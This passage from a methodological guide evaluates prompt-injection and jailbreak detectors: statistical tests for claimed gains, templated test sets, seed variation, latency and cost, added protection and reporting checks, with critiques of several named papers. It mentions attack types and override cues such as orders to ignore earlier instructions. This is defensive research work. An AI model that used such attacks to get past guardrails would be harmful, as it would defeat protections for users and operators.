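The structural rules are harder to credit with the improvement. On deepset-v2, they appear to add about seven detections to the 122 that DeBERTa and the word rules made, but they respond only to repeated words and question-and-answer pairs. Ji and colleagues don't report how many deepset-v2 attacks contain either. If hardly any do, random variation between training runs more likely explains the improvement.

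All four baselines are released detectors from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the paper never mentions retraining them. This favours the hybrid on safeguard-v2, because it had trained on similar prompts. One baseline, SafeGuard, may have had the same advantage, because its developers released the dataset that safeguard-v2 extends. But the training data can't explain the hybrid's lead over InjecGuard on the two outside sets, because DeBERTa alone had the same training data and got fewer prompts right than InjecGuard on both.

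Ji and colleagues also measured how often 251 attacks succeeded against five language models. With GLM-4, the hybrid cut the number of successful attacks from 180 to 36. They didn't run DeBERTa alone in this experiment, so we can't tell how much the rules added.

### A lead of three prompts

On deepset-v2, the hybrid's accuracy was 91.24% and InjecGuard's was 90.40%. With 354 prompts, that is 323 correct decisions against 320.

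McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a hybrid detector's lead over another detector is real. It uses only the prompts on which exactly one of the two detectors is right. If the detectors are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these prompts. The p-value is the probability that equally good detectors would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

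The best case for the hybrid is that the detectors disagreed on just three prompts and the hybrid was right on all of them. The p-value is then 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, so two equally good detectors would differ this much a quarter of the time. If they disagreed on more prompts for the same gain, the p-value would be higher.

The hybrid's precision and recall suggest a slightly larger lead over InjecGuard. They are consistent with 129 detections and 4 false alarms, which would make its accuracy about 92%, not the published 91.24%. InjecGuard had 123 detections and 3 false alarms. On these figures, the hybrid's best case is that it alone classified six attacks correctly and InjecGuard alone classified one benign prompt correctly, which gives a p-value of 0.125.

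The hybrid had the highest accuracy on all three test sets, but its lead over InjecGuard was only about one prompt on safeguard-v2 and three on ivanleomk-v2. Even the most favourable split across the two outside sets combined, 13 to 5, gives a p-value of about 0.10. The hybrid also raised more false alarms than InjecGuard on all three sets while catching more attacks, and a lower threshold would produce the same pattern. It may well be the better detector, but showing that would take a comparison at the same false-positive rate and many more prompts.

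Two accuracies aren't enough to run this test. Suppose detector A gets 930 of 1,000 prompts right and detector B gets 945. The p-value depends on how often they disagree:

| Only B is right | Only A is right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.017 |
| 65 | 50 | 0.19 |

B leads by 15 prompts in every row, but the evidence that it is the better detector ranges from overwhelming to weak. Papers should therefore publish the two disagreement counts or, better, each detector's decision on every prompt.

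The same problem affects the ablation. On deepset-v2, the complete hybrid got 14 more prompts right than DeBERTa alone. That gain would be statistically significant if the two versions disagreed on no more than about 40 prompts. They made 76 errors in total, so they could have disagreed on more than that.

### How many prompts a claim needs

A detector that gets 46 of 50 prompts right has an accuracy of 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. A detector with a true accuracy of 85% would do at least this well about one time in nine. With 460 of 500 right, the interval narrows to 89–94%.

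Checking whether two such intervals overlap is a poor way to compare detectors that ran on the same prompts. A paired test is better because it removes the variation caused by prompts that are hard for both detectors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons and for choosing the sample size in advance. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, a two-point gap in accuracy is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions.

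Evaluators can estimate the number of prompts they need from the gain they hope to detect and the share of prompts on which the detectors disagree. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the approximate formula is:

prompts = 7.84 × share of disagreements / gain²

If the detectors disagree on 5% of prompts, confirming a one-point gain takes about 3,900 prompts (7.84 × 0.05 / 0.01²). If the claim is about recall at a fixed false-positive rate, all of those prompts have to be attacks, and Deepset-v2 contains only 154.

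By the rule of three, a detector that raises no false alarms on *n* benign prompts could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 3/*n*. A claim that the rate is below 1% therefore needs at least 300 benign prompts with no false alarms.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) adds a new component to a baseline of 26 pattern-matching detectors. The component looks for word sequences that resemble known attacks. On 116 prompts from Deepset's dataset, it raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 of 60, with no false alarms on the 56 benign prompts. By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could still be about 5%. On NotInject's 339 hard benign prompts, adding the component raised false alarms from 3 to 13.

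The increases in attacks caught and in false alarms are both too large to put down to chance. If the new component only ever adds alarms, the disagreements are 13 to 0 on the attacks (p = 0.0002) and 10 to 0 on NotInject (p = 0.002). However, Munirathinam switched off the system's own transformer classifier for this ablation, so the result doesn't show whether the new component would add anything to a transformer, which probably already catches many of the same rephrased attacks.

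### Prompts made from one template

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Prompts from one template aren't, because a detector will usually catch all of them or none, depending on whether it recognises the template.

Munirathinam's other test set combines six kinds of document with five styles of attack to make 30 attacks. The pattern-matching baseline caught 24. An added component that looks for abrupt changes in writing style caught the other six, with no false alarms. If those six successes are treated as independent, the gain has a p-value of 0.03. But each style of attack appears in exactly six documents, so the baseline probably missed all six attacks of one style. In that case, the six successes are not independent and count as only one.

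Munirathinam later ran the writing-style component alone on 30 attacks in new documents, with less obvious wording. It caught none.

A rough formula gives the number of independent prompts that a templated set is worth. If each template produces *m* prompts, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a template (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then:

effective number = total prompts / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

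With 500 prompts from ten templates and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of prompts is 500 / 25.5, or about 20. The 500 machine-tuned attacks that Tehabsim and colleagues tested are an extreme case because they all share one request.

The solution is to resample whole templates. The evaluator draws templates at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates the difference between the two detectors. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions this way, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. Ignoring this dependence can make results look much more precise than they are. *evalci* notes that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when a test samples the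 same item repeatedly.

Resampling can't make up for having very few templates. A test set made from four templates gives little evidence of how a detector will perform on a fifth, however many prompts it contains.

### Variation between training runs

Training a transformer twice on the same data gives two slightly different detectors, because the starting values of some weights and the order of the prompts are random. Akhi trained the same DeBERTa classifier with three random seeds, and its accuracy on unfamiliar attack types had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

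In the ablation by Ji and colleagues, the rules raised accuracy on deepset-v2 by 4.0 points, but the paper gives only one figure for each version. If their training runs varied as much as Akhi's, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2), so chance could easily produce a gain of 4.0. This is only a rough check, because Akhi's test is different and may produce more variation. Training each version five or ten times would better show whether the gain is real.

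Akhi's mean accuracy over only three runs was 75.5%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 84%.

Developers who try many seeds and publish the best one will overstate their detector's performance. Tehabsim and colleagues found a possible case in MTK, whose released code sets a specific seed for each language model. They ran MTK with 50 seeds and ranked the seeds by mean AUROC. The released seed ranked second for Llama 2 and first for Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. If the released seeds had been chosen arbitrarily, the chance of them ranking that high for all four models would be about one in three million.

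Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why the developers chose those seeds. Choosing a seed on validation data is legitimate if the developers then test it on new prompts and report the spread across seeds. MTK's seed also determines which attack prompts go into the test, so a seed may rank high partly because its test is easier.

Mean AUROC varied little between seeds, but detection rates for individual attack families varied widely. With Mistral, at a 5% false-positive rate, MTK caught from 0% to 100% of the attacks that share one request, depending on the seed. The median over 50 seeds was 30%, and with the released seed it was 100%. When the team fixed the test prompts and changed only MTK's stored examples, detection still ranged from 0% to 100%.

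### Rules added to a frozen transformer

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* avoids much of the training noise in its test of hand-written rules. It fine-tunes RoBERTa, a small transformer similar to BERT, then freezes it. A logistic regression combines RoBERTa's output with scores from the rules. The frozen transformer is the same with and without the rules, so any difference must come from the rules or the logistic regression.

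The rules add points for signs of an attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions (3.6 points) or a fake system message (3.1). They subtract points when a prompt seems only to discuss jailbreaks. The paper repeated the experiment with three random divisions of the training data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

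| Test set | RoBERTa alone | With separate rule scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 55.1% ± 9.9 | 56.3% ± 6.7 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 43.6% ± 4.4 | 45.6% ± 2.6 |
| Injections and benign prompts from Qualifire | 10.0% ± 2.1 | 11.8% ± 0.6 |
| Injections and trigger-word prompts | 11.1% ± 10.9 | 27.9% ± 3.8 |

Three of the gains are two points or less and smaller than the standard deviation for RoBERTa alone. The fourth is much larger, but it depends on very few prompts, because that test set has 339 benign prompts and a 1% false-positive rate allows only three false alarms. The rules lowered detection from 56.9% to 53.2% at a 10% false-positive rate and lowered AUROC from 0.834 to 0.762.

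The small gains could still be real. Both versions used the same three data splits, so the paper could have reported the difference between them on each split. A gain of about two points on all three would be more convincing than two averages with overlapping spreads.

### A hybrid of three experts

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* combines three defences, or "experts", built on Llama 3 8B. The first rejects an input if the model's prediction of the first token in its answer is very uncertain. The second is trained to label its answer as sure or unsure. The third removes the dominant pattern from the model's internal representation of the text, which is meant to make the model less sensitive to altered words. A small network uses 31 features to combine the experts. The ML Routing version picks one expert for each input, and the LWV Fusion version takes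 a weighted average of all three.

The paper compares the hybrid with its individual experts on four question-answering datasets. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, ML Routing had an accuracy of 95.1% and the best single expert had 81.7%. But ML Routing refused to answer 14.1% of the questions, and its accuracy was calculated only on the rest. It answered 81.7% of all the questions correctly (0.859 × 95.1%), the same share as the single expert, which answered every question.

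| Dataset | Best single expert | ML Routing, answered questions | ML Routing, all questions (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.7% | 95.1% | 81.7% |
| HotpotQA | 79.3% | 88.0% | 68.5% |
| CSQA | 78.6% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| SIQA | 80.0% | 91.6% | 91.3% |

Refusing a hard question can be better than answering it wrongly, so the last column isn't the only fair measure. A better comparison would let the single expert refuse the same share of questions.

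Refusals don't explain the gains on CSQA and SIQA, but the network's input features might. Five of the 31 features identify the dataset a question comes from. Another measures how far an altered input has moved from the original, but a deployed detector wouldn't have the original. The paper needs an ablation without these six features.

The paper doesn't test the individual experts on prompt injections or jailbreaks. On these attacks, it compares the two hybrid versions only with ProtectAI v1 and NeMoGuard, so the hybrids' strong detection rates aren't evidence that combining the experts helped.

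The false-positive rates aren't matched either. The injection test uses the SafeGuard dataset, which Ji and colleagues report is about 30% attacks. If ML Routing's accuracy of 82.65% covers all prompts, then 0.8265 = 0.30 × 0.9038 + 0.70 × (1 − FPR), where 0.9038 is the share of attacks it caught. This gives a false-positive rate of about 21%, compared with about 1% for ProtectAI v1 and 56% for LWV Fusion by the same calculation. The paper reports no false-positive rates for the two jailbreak sets because it tested only attacks.

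The missing experiment would take fairly little work, since the experts already exist. The developers could run each expert alone on SafeGuard, set every threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on separate benign prompts, and compare the experts' recall with that of ML Routing and of a simple average of the three scores. They would also need to use one entropy threshold throughout, because the paper uses a different one for each attack dataset (4.60, 2.50 and 0.67), and in a real application nobody can know in advance which kind of attack is coming.

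## Measuring speed, cost and added protection

Every component of a hybrid detector takes time and memory, so even a real gain in detection may not justify the added time and memory. The same is true of a large guardrail model that catches slightly more attacks than a small classifier. A fair comparison has to show how long each detector takes, what it costs to run, and how many attacks it stops that would otherwise have succeeded.

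### Timing detectors

The choice of hardware can reverse a ranking. Zizzo and colleagues timed most of their 15 defences on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor (GPU), one prompt at a time. The table gives some of their results.

| Defence | Hardware | Memory | Mean latency | Prompts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangKit injection detection | GPU | 0.09 GB | 11.7 ms | 170 |
| LangKit injection detection | 10 CPU cores | 0.09 GB | 110.1 ms | 12 |
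| Random forest | 10 CPU cores | 0.42 GB | 14.2 ms | 71 |
| DeBERTa | GPU | 0.37 GB | 18.9 ms | 61 |
| Llama Guard 2 | GPU | 16.07 GB | 141 ms | 7.6 |
| NeMo-inspired rail | GPU | 26.03 GB | 491 ms | 2.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | GPU | 16.34 GB | 950 ms | 1.4 |

LangKit is faster than DeBERTa when both run on the GPU. If a paper timed LangKit on the CPU and DeBERTa on the GPU, DeBERTa would appear almost six times faster.

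Mean latency can also mislead, because a few slow requests raise it. LangKit's latency on the GPU had a standard deviation of 17.3 ms, larger than its mean. Its throughput of 170 prompts per second corresponds to only about 6 ms per prompt. Most requests were probably much faster than the mean, and a few were very slow, perhaps while the software was starting up.

Artificial Analysis avoided the start-up problem in its 2026 comparison by discarding the first 20 requests to each model. It then timed 450 fixed prompts of varied lengths, one at a time. It partnered with NVIDIA on the comparison, which includes several of NVIDIA's guardrail models, but says it did the analysis independently.

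Every model except OpenAI's moderation service ran on the same class of GPU, and Artificial Analysis timed those models on the machine that hosted them. It called OpenAI's service over the internet, so that service's latency includes network time and isn't directly comparable with the others. Artificial Analysis reports average latency, which doesn't show how slow the slowest requests were.

Evaluators can time detectors fairly as follows:

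1. Run every detector on the same machine, with the same prompts. Include long prompts if the application receives them, and report short and long ones separately.
2. Send some warm-up requests and discard their timings.
3. Time the whole check, including splitting long prompts and reading the verdict from a model's answer.
4. Send one prompt at a time to measure latency. Then use the same batch size for every detector, or simulate the application's traffic, to measure throughput.
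5. Report the median and the 95th percentile, which is the time within which 95% of requests finish.
6. For a hosted service, report the total time and estimate the network's share by timing very short requests from the same location.

Customers of a hosted service also wait for the network, so total response time is the right measure for choosing a product. Response time without network delay is better for comparing the models.

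The 95th percentile of latency needs many measurements. With 100 requests it depends on about the slowest five, and with 1,000 on about the slowest 50.

Corll reports all three figures for the Mirror classifier and the smaller Prompt Guard 2:

| Latency | Linear classifier | Prompt Guard 2, 22M version |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.13 ms | 49.4 ms |
| Mean | 0.32 ms | 109.2 ms |
| 95th percentile | 1.40 ms | 324.4 ms |

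Corll ran both detectors on the same machine but doesn't name the hardware. Zizzo and colleagues measured 18.4 ms for ProtectAI v2, a larger transformer, on a GPU, so Corll may have used a CPU. If a GPU sped up Prompt Guard 2 as much as it did LangKit, its median would fall to about 5 ms, and the linear classifier would still be about 40 times faster.

Few people would notice an extra 49 ms before a chatbot's answer. But an agent that checks 20 tool outputs one after another would wait about 2.2 seconds for Prompt Guard 2 (20 × 109.2 ms). If the delays were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one check took longer than 324 ms (1 − 0.95²⁰).

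The delay users experience can be shorter than the detector's latency. An application can run a prompt detector alongside the main model and withhold the answer until the check finishes. This hides some or all of the delay, but the application then uses compute to answer attacks that it later blocks. With a detector that reads responses, the application may have to hold back text it would otherwise show word by word.

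### Memory and price

The defences that Zizzo and colleagues tested need between 91 MB and 26 GB of memory. Memory use is a poor predictor of speed. Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3.0 both need about 16 GB, but Granite Guardian took nearly seven times as long.

Papers also count memory differently. Zizzo and colleagues report that SmoothLLM needs 13.48 GB because they include the language model it queries. Wang and colleagues report no extra memory because they assume the application already runs that model. Counting only the extra memory is better for deciding whether to add a detector to an existing system, while including the model is better if the detector will run separately.

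For a detector on rented hardware, the price per prompt is the hourly rental price divided by the number of prompts checked in an hour. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, DeBERTa, at 61 prompts per second, would cost about $9 per million prompts. Llama Guard 2 would cost about $73 per million and Granite Guardian about $390. These figures assume that the GPU is always busy, so the price per prompt would be higher for an application with little traffic. Processing prompts in batches would probably lower the price.

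### Comparing accuracy and cost together

Ranking detectors by accuracy or speed alone favours those that do poorly on the other measure. On IBM's unseen prompts, Granite Guardian detected 13 more jailbreaks than DeBERTa, but it had 50 times the latency and used 44 times the memory. Corll's linear classifier is extremely fast, but it flagged more than half of a set of harmless security documents.

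Artificial Analysis plots average F1 against latency, so the best models are at the top left. This is a good format, although TPR at a fixed FPR would be a better vertical axis, for the reasons given earlier. This kind of plot also shows which detectors a buyer can rule out. For example, a buyer with traffic similar to IBM's unseen test would have no reason to choose Llama Guard 2, because ProtectAI v2 was faster and smaller, caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms in that test.

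The operator can set a maximum latency and price, discard every remaining detector that exceeds either, and pick the one with the highest TPR at the chosen FPR. Artificial Analysis suggests that the choice between models that are accurate enough usually depends on latency and cost, but that a real-time deadline or very high volume can rule out the most accurate ones.

Running two detectors in sequence is sometimes a good compromise. If Corll's system ran Prompt Guard 2 only on prompts the linear classifier had flagged, it would skip the slow check for most traffic. The linear classifier flagged 11.2% of benign test prompts, so the mean delay for benign prompts would be about 12.6 ms (0.32 + 0.112 × 109.2) instead of 109.2 ms. However, if the system blocked only prompts that both detectors flagged, it would catch at most 44% of the attacks, because Prompt Guard 2 missed the rest. A paper that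 proposes such a sequence has to report the sequence's overall accuracy as well as its latency.

### Added protection

A detector's added protection is the number of attacks it stops that would otherwise get past the model's own refusals and any earlier filters. A detector with a lower TPR can therefore add more protection than one with a higher TPR, if it stops more of the attacks that those defenses miss.

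In an invented example, an application receives 1,000 attacks. The model would refuse 800 of them, and an existing keyword filter stops 50 of the other 200. The operator wants to add one of two detectors with the same FPR.

| What would happen without a new detector | Attacks | Detector A flags | Detector B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 800 | 790 | 450 |
| The keyword filter stops the attack | 50 | 50 | 30 |
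| The attack succeeds | 150 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 600 |

Detector A has a TPR of 90% and detector B has a TPR of 60%, but A prevents only 60 successful attacks, while B prevents 120. With A, 90 attacks still succeed, compared with 30 with B.

To measure added protection, evaluators first run the attacks through the application without the new detector and identify which ones produce harmful responses. They then count how many of those attacks each detector flags. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so evaluators should run each prompt several times. They should also check a sample of the responses by hand, since automated judges can greatly overstate how many are harmful. Like other scores on fixed prompts, added-protection scores do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

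Wang and colleagues ran nine sets of jailbreaks against Llama 3 8B with and without various guardrails. GPT-4o rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful jailbreak.

The averages over all nine sets may be misleading because three of the sets contain different prompts for each guardrail. In a fourth, the success rate rises from 22.7% without a guardrail to 89.3% with SmoothLLM, which looks like a scoring error. The right-hand columns are averages over the other five sets.

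| Guardrail | Caught, all nine sets | Succeeded, all nine sets | Caught, five sets (derived) | Succeeded, five sets (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – | 7.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 40.3% | 16.3% | 51.2% | 3.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 51.0% | 30.3% | 67.5% | 6.9% |

SmoothLLM catches more attacks in both comparisons, but Prompt Guard stops more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On the five sets, most of the attacks SmoothLLM caught must have been ones that Llama 3 would have refused anyway.

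Added protection also depends on the model being protected. Prompt Guard's average detection rate was 40.4% with Vicuna-13B, almost the same as with Llama 3. But Vicuna refuses far fewer attacks, so Prompt Guard cut the attack success rate by 30.6 percentage points, from 64.9% to 34.3%, compared with 7.4 points for Llama 3.

Both models are old, so neither figure is a good guide to a current application. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It can help an operator judge how much a model already refuses, but an overall score doesn't show whether a detector catches the attacks that the model misses.

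### Security, efficiency and utility

Wang and colleagues combine these considerations in what they call the Security-Efficiency-Utility framework:

- **Security** covers the share of attacks that succeed and the share that pass the guardrail.
- **Efficiency** covers extra delay and extra GPU memory. Each is the figure for the model with the guardrail minus the figure for the model alone.
- **Utility** is measured by the FPR on benign prompts.

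Measuring extra delay this way accounts for the time saved when a guardrail blocks a prompt before the model answers. For some attacks, the extra delay was negative.

The results show trade-offs between protection, speed and false positives. The version of GuardReasoner that checks prompts had the lowest attack success rate, 13.5%, but it reasons before each verdict and was among the slowest and largest guardrails. SelfDefend's direct version reduced the success rate to 16.0% but flagged 22.1% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. WildGuard's FPR on the same prompts was above 10% when it checked only the prompt and below 5% when it also read the response. However, reading the response took longer, and slightly more attacks succeeded (15.8%, compared with 14.3%).

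Wang and colleagues rank 13 guardrails by rescaling each of the five measures so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then averaging the results. The table includes an estimate for using no guardrail.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeed | Delay score | Memory score | FPR score | Average of all five scores (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
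| Llama Guard, checking responses | 22.5% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| WildGuard, checking prompts | 14.3% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| No guardrail (estimate) | 23.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 13.5% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Using no guardrail would rank about seventh, because a system that does nothing scores well on three of the five measures. GuardReasoner prevented more successful attacks than any other guardrail but ranks last, below the perplexity filter, which prevented none on average.

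Llama Guard's second place has another cause. For guardrails that check responses, the share of attacks that "pass" equals the share that succeed, so the model's refusals raise the guardrail's score. A response checker that flagged nothing would score about 0.88. Llama Guard scored 0.90 and lowered the attack success rate by only 1.2 points.

The five separate measures are more useful than their average because an operator can set limits on delay, memory and false positive rate, then choose the guardrail within those limits that allows the fewest successful attacks.

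### Adding a check on the response

The same reasoning applies to a second check from the same developer. *GuardrailAgent* tests systems that check the prompt first and then the response. It uses only jailbreaks that drew an unsafe response from the unprotected model, ChatGLM3-6B, so the model's refusals can't inflate the results. It reports the share of these attacks that the prompt check misses and the share of those misses that the response check catches. Multiplying these two shares gives the response check's added protection.

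| System | Missed by the prompt check | Misses caught by the response check | Added by the response check (derived) | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 1.7 points | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 5.6 points | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 2.2 points | 88.5% |

GuardrailAgent's response check catches the largest share of the attacks that reach it, but Llama Guard 4's response check adds more protection because Llama Guard 4's prompt check misses more attacks. The middle column doesn't show which response check is best, since each one receives a different set of missed attacks. Evaluators would have to run all three on the same responses to find out.

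The numbers behind GuardrailAgent's result are also small. Of 1,440 jailbreaks, about 71 (4.9%) got past its prompt check and succeeded. The response check caught 15.9% of those, or about 11 prompts. The paper deliberately used models with weak safety training, so the response check would probably prevent fewer successful attacks on a model that refuses more.

GuardrailAgent's prompt check takes 6.8 seconds on average and its response check takes another 3.6, mostly because it calls an outside language model over the internet. A prompt costs about $0.006 if the prompt check blocks it and $0.009 if it goes through both checks. For a million prompts, the response check would add about $3,000. If 1,000 of those prompts were attacks that would otherwise succeed, the response check would stop about 22 more than the prompt check alone, at roughly $136 each. Nearly every user would also wait an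 extra 3.6 seconds.

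## Reporting a comparison and checking published ones

Readers can check a comparison of detectors only if the report gives them the numbers to do it with. A complete report contains the following:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Attack definition | The written rule, who labelled the prompts, and how often they agreed |
| Data | Every source and its revision, with the number of attacks and benign prompts in each split |
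| Overlap | The checks for copies, near copies and shared templates, and what they found |
| Baselines | Exact version, settings, instruction or policy text, token limit, and which outputs count as a flag |
| Threshold | The rule for choosing it, the prompts used to choose it, and the resulting TPR and FPR |
| Results | Right and wrong decisions for each attack type and each benign set |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, the number of training runs, and the number of versions tried |
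| Cost | Hardware, latency, memory and price |
| Outputs | Every detector's score and verdict on every prompt |
| Interests | Who built the test, who ran the detectors, who paid, and who sells a product in the table |

Goehausen and Sousa, who evaluate their own company's detector, name two common faults in published evaluations: tuning the threshold separately for each dataset and not disclosing the operating point.

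The counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives are probably the most useful thing to report, because readers can calculate every rate from them. Munirathinam reports all four for each version of a detector on each dataset, along with the rule that turns the detector's scores into a verdict.

Counts for each source are nearly as useful. Shire and Kim list 7,952, 4,961, 1,317, 576 and 1,831 benign prompts from five sources, which add up to their stated total of 16,637. They took 8,423, 676 and 126 injections from three public datasets. One dataset supplied 91% of the public injections, which a reader would want to know before calling the benchmark broad.

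### Checks that need only a calculator

Some errors in published tables are visible without access to the data:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Constant answer | With A attacks among N prompts, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2A / (N + A). A detector's best F1 over all thresholds can't be lower. |
| Whole numbers | Recall times the number of attacks should be close to a whole number. |
| Accuracy limit | Accuracy can't exceed 1 minus missed attacks divided by all prompts. |
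| Balanced test | If half the prompts are attacks, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign prompts that pass. |
| Combined sets | Recall on two test sets together must lie between the recalls on each. |
| Yes/no verdicts | An AUROC calculated from verdicts is just the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so it describes one operating point. |

A failed check means that at least one number is wrong. It doesn't show which number, or why.

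### GuardNet

*GuardNet* (June 2026) presents an ensemble of three small recurrent neural networks with about 47 million parameters in total. The ensemble's F1 of 0.92 comes from 50 prompts that a language model wrote. The paper scores at least eight versions of the detector on the same prompts and reports the highest F1 each version reached as the threshold was varied. The final ensemble scored about 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.50 and 0.92 at 0.65.

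The paper itself warns that tuning a threshold on test data gives optimistic results. It sometimes calls the 50 prompts a validation set, which is a fair description of how its developers used them.

The previous version of the ensemble scored 0.8718 and the final one 0.9231. Those scores are consistent with 17 attacks caught and five errors, then 18 caught and three errors, so the final version may have made just two fewer errors. The paper describes both versions identically, with the same three networks, averaging and threshold, so readers can't tell what improved the score.

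The second test is JBB-Behaviors, with 200 prompts. The published rates are consistent with an even split between harmful and benign prompts, for which flagging everything gives an F1 of 200 / 300, or 0.667. One earlier version of the detector also scored 0.667. The final ensemble scored 0.714, which is 0.047 higher than flagging everything. Its recall was 0.85 and its FPR was 0.53, so it flagged more than half of the benign prompts.

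*GuardNet* reports an F1 of 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors. According to a note under the table, this is the best F1 found by varying the threshold on JBB-Behaviors itself, and it comes from a threshold of 0.80. The paper calls the evaluation blind but doesn't give the F1 at 0.65, the threshold chosen beforehand.

The table also lists a best F1 of 0.000 for ProtectAI v2. On a balanced set, a detector that returns scores can always reach 0.667 with a threshold low enough to flag everything, so the search for the best F1 can't have included every threshold. The paper also presents this zero as a sign of memorisation but, as noted earlier, ProtectAI's model isn't meant to flag plain requests like these.

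The row for Llama 3.1 8B, used as an LLM judge, is also inconsistent. Its recall of 0.91 and FPR of 0.08 give an F1 of 0.915, but the printed F1 is 0.807. If the two rates are right, Llama 3.1 should rank first instead of second. Either way, it is well ahead of the ensemble.

To its credit, *GuardNet* makes most of these problems easy to find. It discloses that the model that wrote the 50 prompts may have reproduced public attacks, and says that so few prompts can't support claims of statistical significance. It also lists versions that failed and excludes one whose origin was uncertain. Its abstract states that larger language models did better on JBB-Behaviors.

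The conclusion is less careful and describes the ensemble as "highly effective". All ten authors list an affiliation with Quickium Technology, and the paper describes plans for a proprietary successor. The results support the smaller claim that the ensemble ranked this set's harmful requests above its benign ones more often than three released classifiers did (AUROC 0.747, against 0.650 for the best of the three).

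### Attacks from one source, benign text from another

*Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect results for three of four classifiers. It also reports each classifier's errors, so readers can calculate the accuracy.

| Classifier | Test prompts | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged | Accuracy (derived) |
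|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 40,086 | 102 | 28 | 99.7% |
| Random forest | 40,086 | 72 | 115 | 99.5% |
| Naive Bayes (word weights) | 40,086 | 201 | 100 | 99.2% |
| Feedforward network | 36,494 | 1,460 | 1,250 | 92.6% |

The paper names the random forest as the best, but the LSTM made 57 fewer errors. The random forest missed fewer attacks, so it could be the better choice for someone who cares mainly about recall, but it also raised four times as many false alarms.

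Shaheer and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.77 for the feedforward network. Half of its test prompts were attacks, so its accuracy must be the average of its recall on attacks (about 0.92) and on benign prompts (about 0.93), which is about 0.926. They notice that 0.77 doesn't fit the other results but leave it in the table.

The different test totals show that the feedforward network wasn't tested on the same set of prompts as the others. Shaheer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and attribute this to the random forest having trained on a lot more data. The totals don't fit that explanation well. With the 80/20 split the paper describes, 40,086 test prompts imply about 160,300 training prompts for both the random forest and the LSTM, compared with about 146,000 for the feedforward network. The random forest would then have had about 10% more training data than the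 feedforward network and no more than the LSTM.

The bigger problem is that the attacks and the benign prompts came from different sources. The attacks are all entries to HackAPrompt, a competition in which players tried to make a model print a set phrase. For benign prompts, the dataset uses only sentences from the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. A classifier could therefore score well by learning to tell instructions from encyclopedia text. Naive Bayes ignores word order and still got 99.2% right, which suggests that vocabulary alone nearly separates the two sources.

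Shaheer and colleagues have a partial defence, because they want to protect applications with one fixed task, where users are supposed to supply data and any instruction is suspicious. They say this scenario is quite specific and doesn't cover chatbots. But even for a translation tool, the test doesn't show what happens when a user pastes in a recipe or an email that contains ordinary instructions.

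They also tried to remove one obvious shortcut by replacing the competition's target word, "PWNED", with random strings. This was sensible. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) advises against using the main HackAPrompt dataset partly because a detector might learn little except to recognise that word. (HiddenLayer develops a competing detector, but its objection is easy to verify from the prompts.)

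The replacement may have kept duplicates from being removed. The paper describes the replacement before the deletion of exact copies. If the work happened in that order, two identical entries would have received different random strings, and exact matching would have kept both.

Near copies are likely too, because players often resubmit an attack with small changes. A data sample printed in the paper includes entries with the same opening words, sent within minutes of each other. Each entry has a session identifier, so the team could have kept all entries from a session on the same side of the split, but the paper doesn't mention doing this.

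*Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports a related mistake and how it was fixed. In an early version of the dataset, the attacks were single sentences with a median length of about 20 words, while the benign documents had a median of about 120, so a classifier could get a near-perfect score from length alone. The fix was to insert each attack into the middle of a benign document. The paper also kept near-duplicate attacks on the same side of the split.

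For AI agents, *Passing the Test You Trained On* runs the same tool calls with and without an attack in the data, and labels an output as injected only if it differs between the two runs. The benign and malicious examples therefore come from the same tools and tasks, and an output that the attack didn't reach keeps its benign label.

### One error in 116 prompts

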